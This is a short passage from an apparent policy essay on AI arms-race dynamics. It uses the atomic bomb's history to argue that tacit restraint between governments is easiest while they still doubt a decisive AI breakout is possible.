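Much of this disagreement is about whether a breakout would be decisive, and governments may become more certain as AI advances. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this happening with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States greatly increased its spending. If AI follows the same course, tacit restraint will be easiest to start while governments still doubt that anyone can win.
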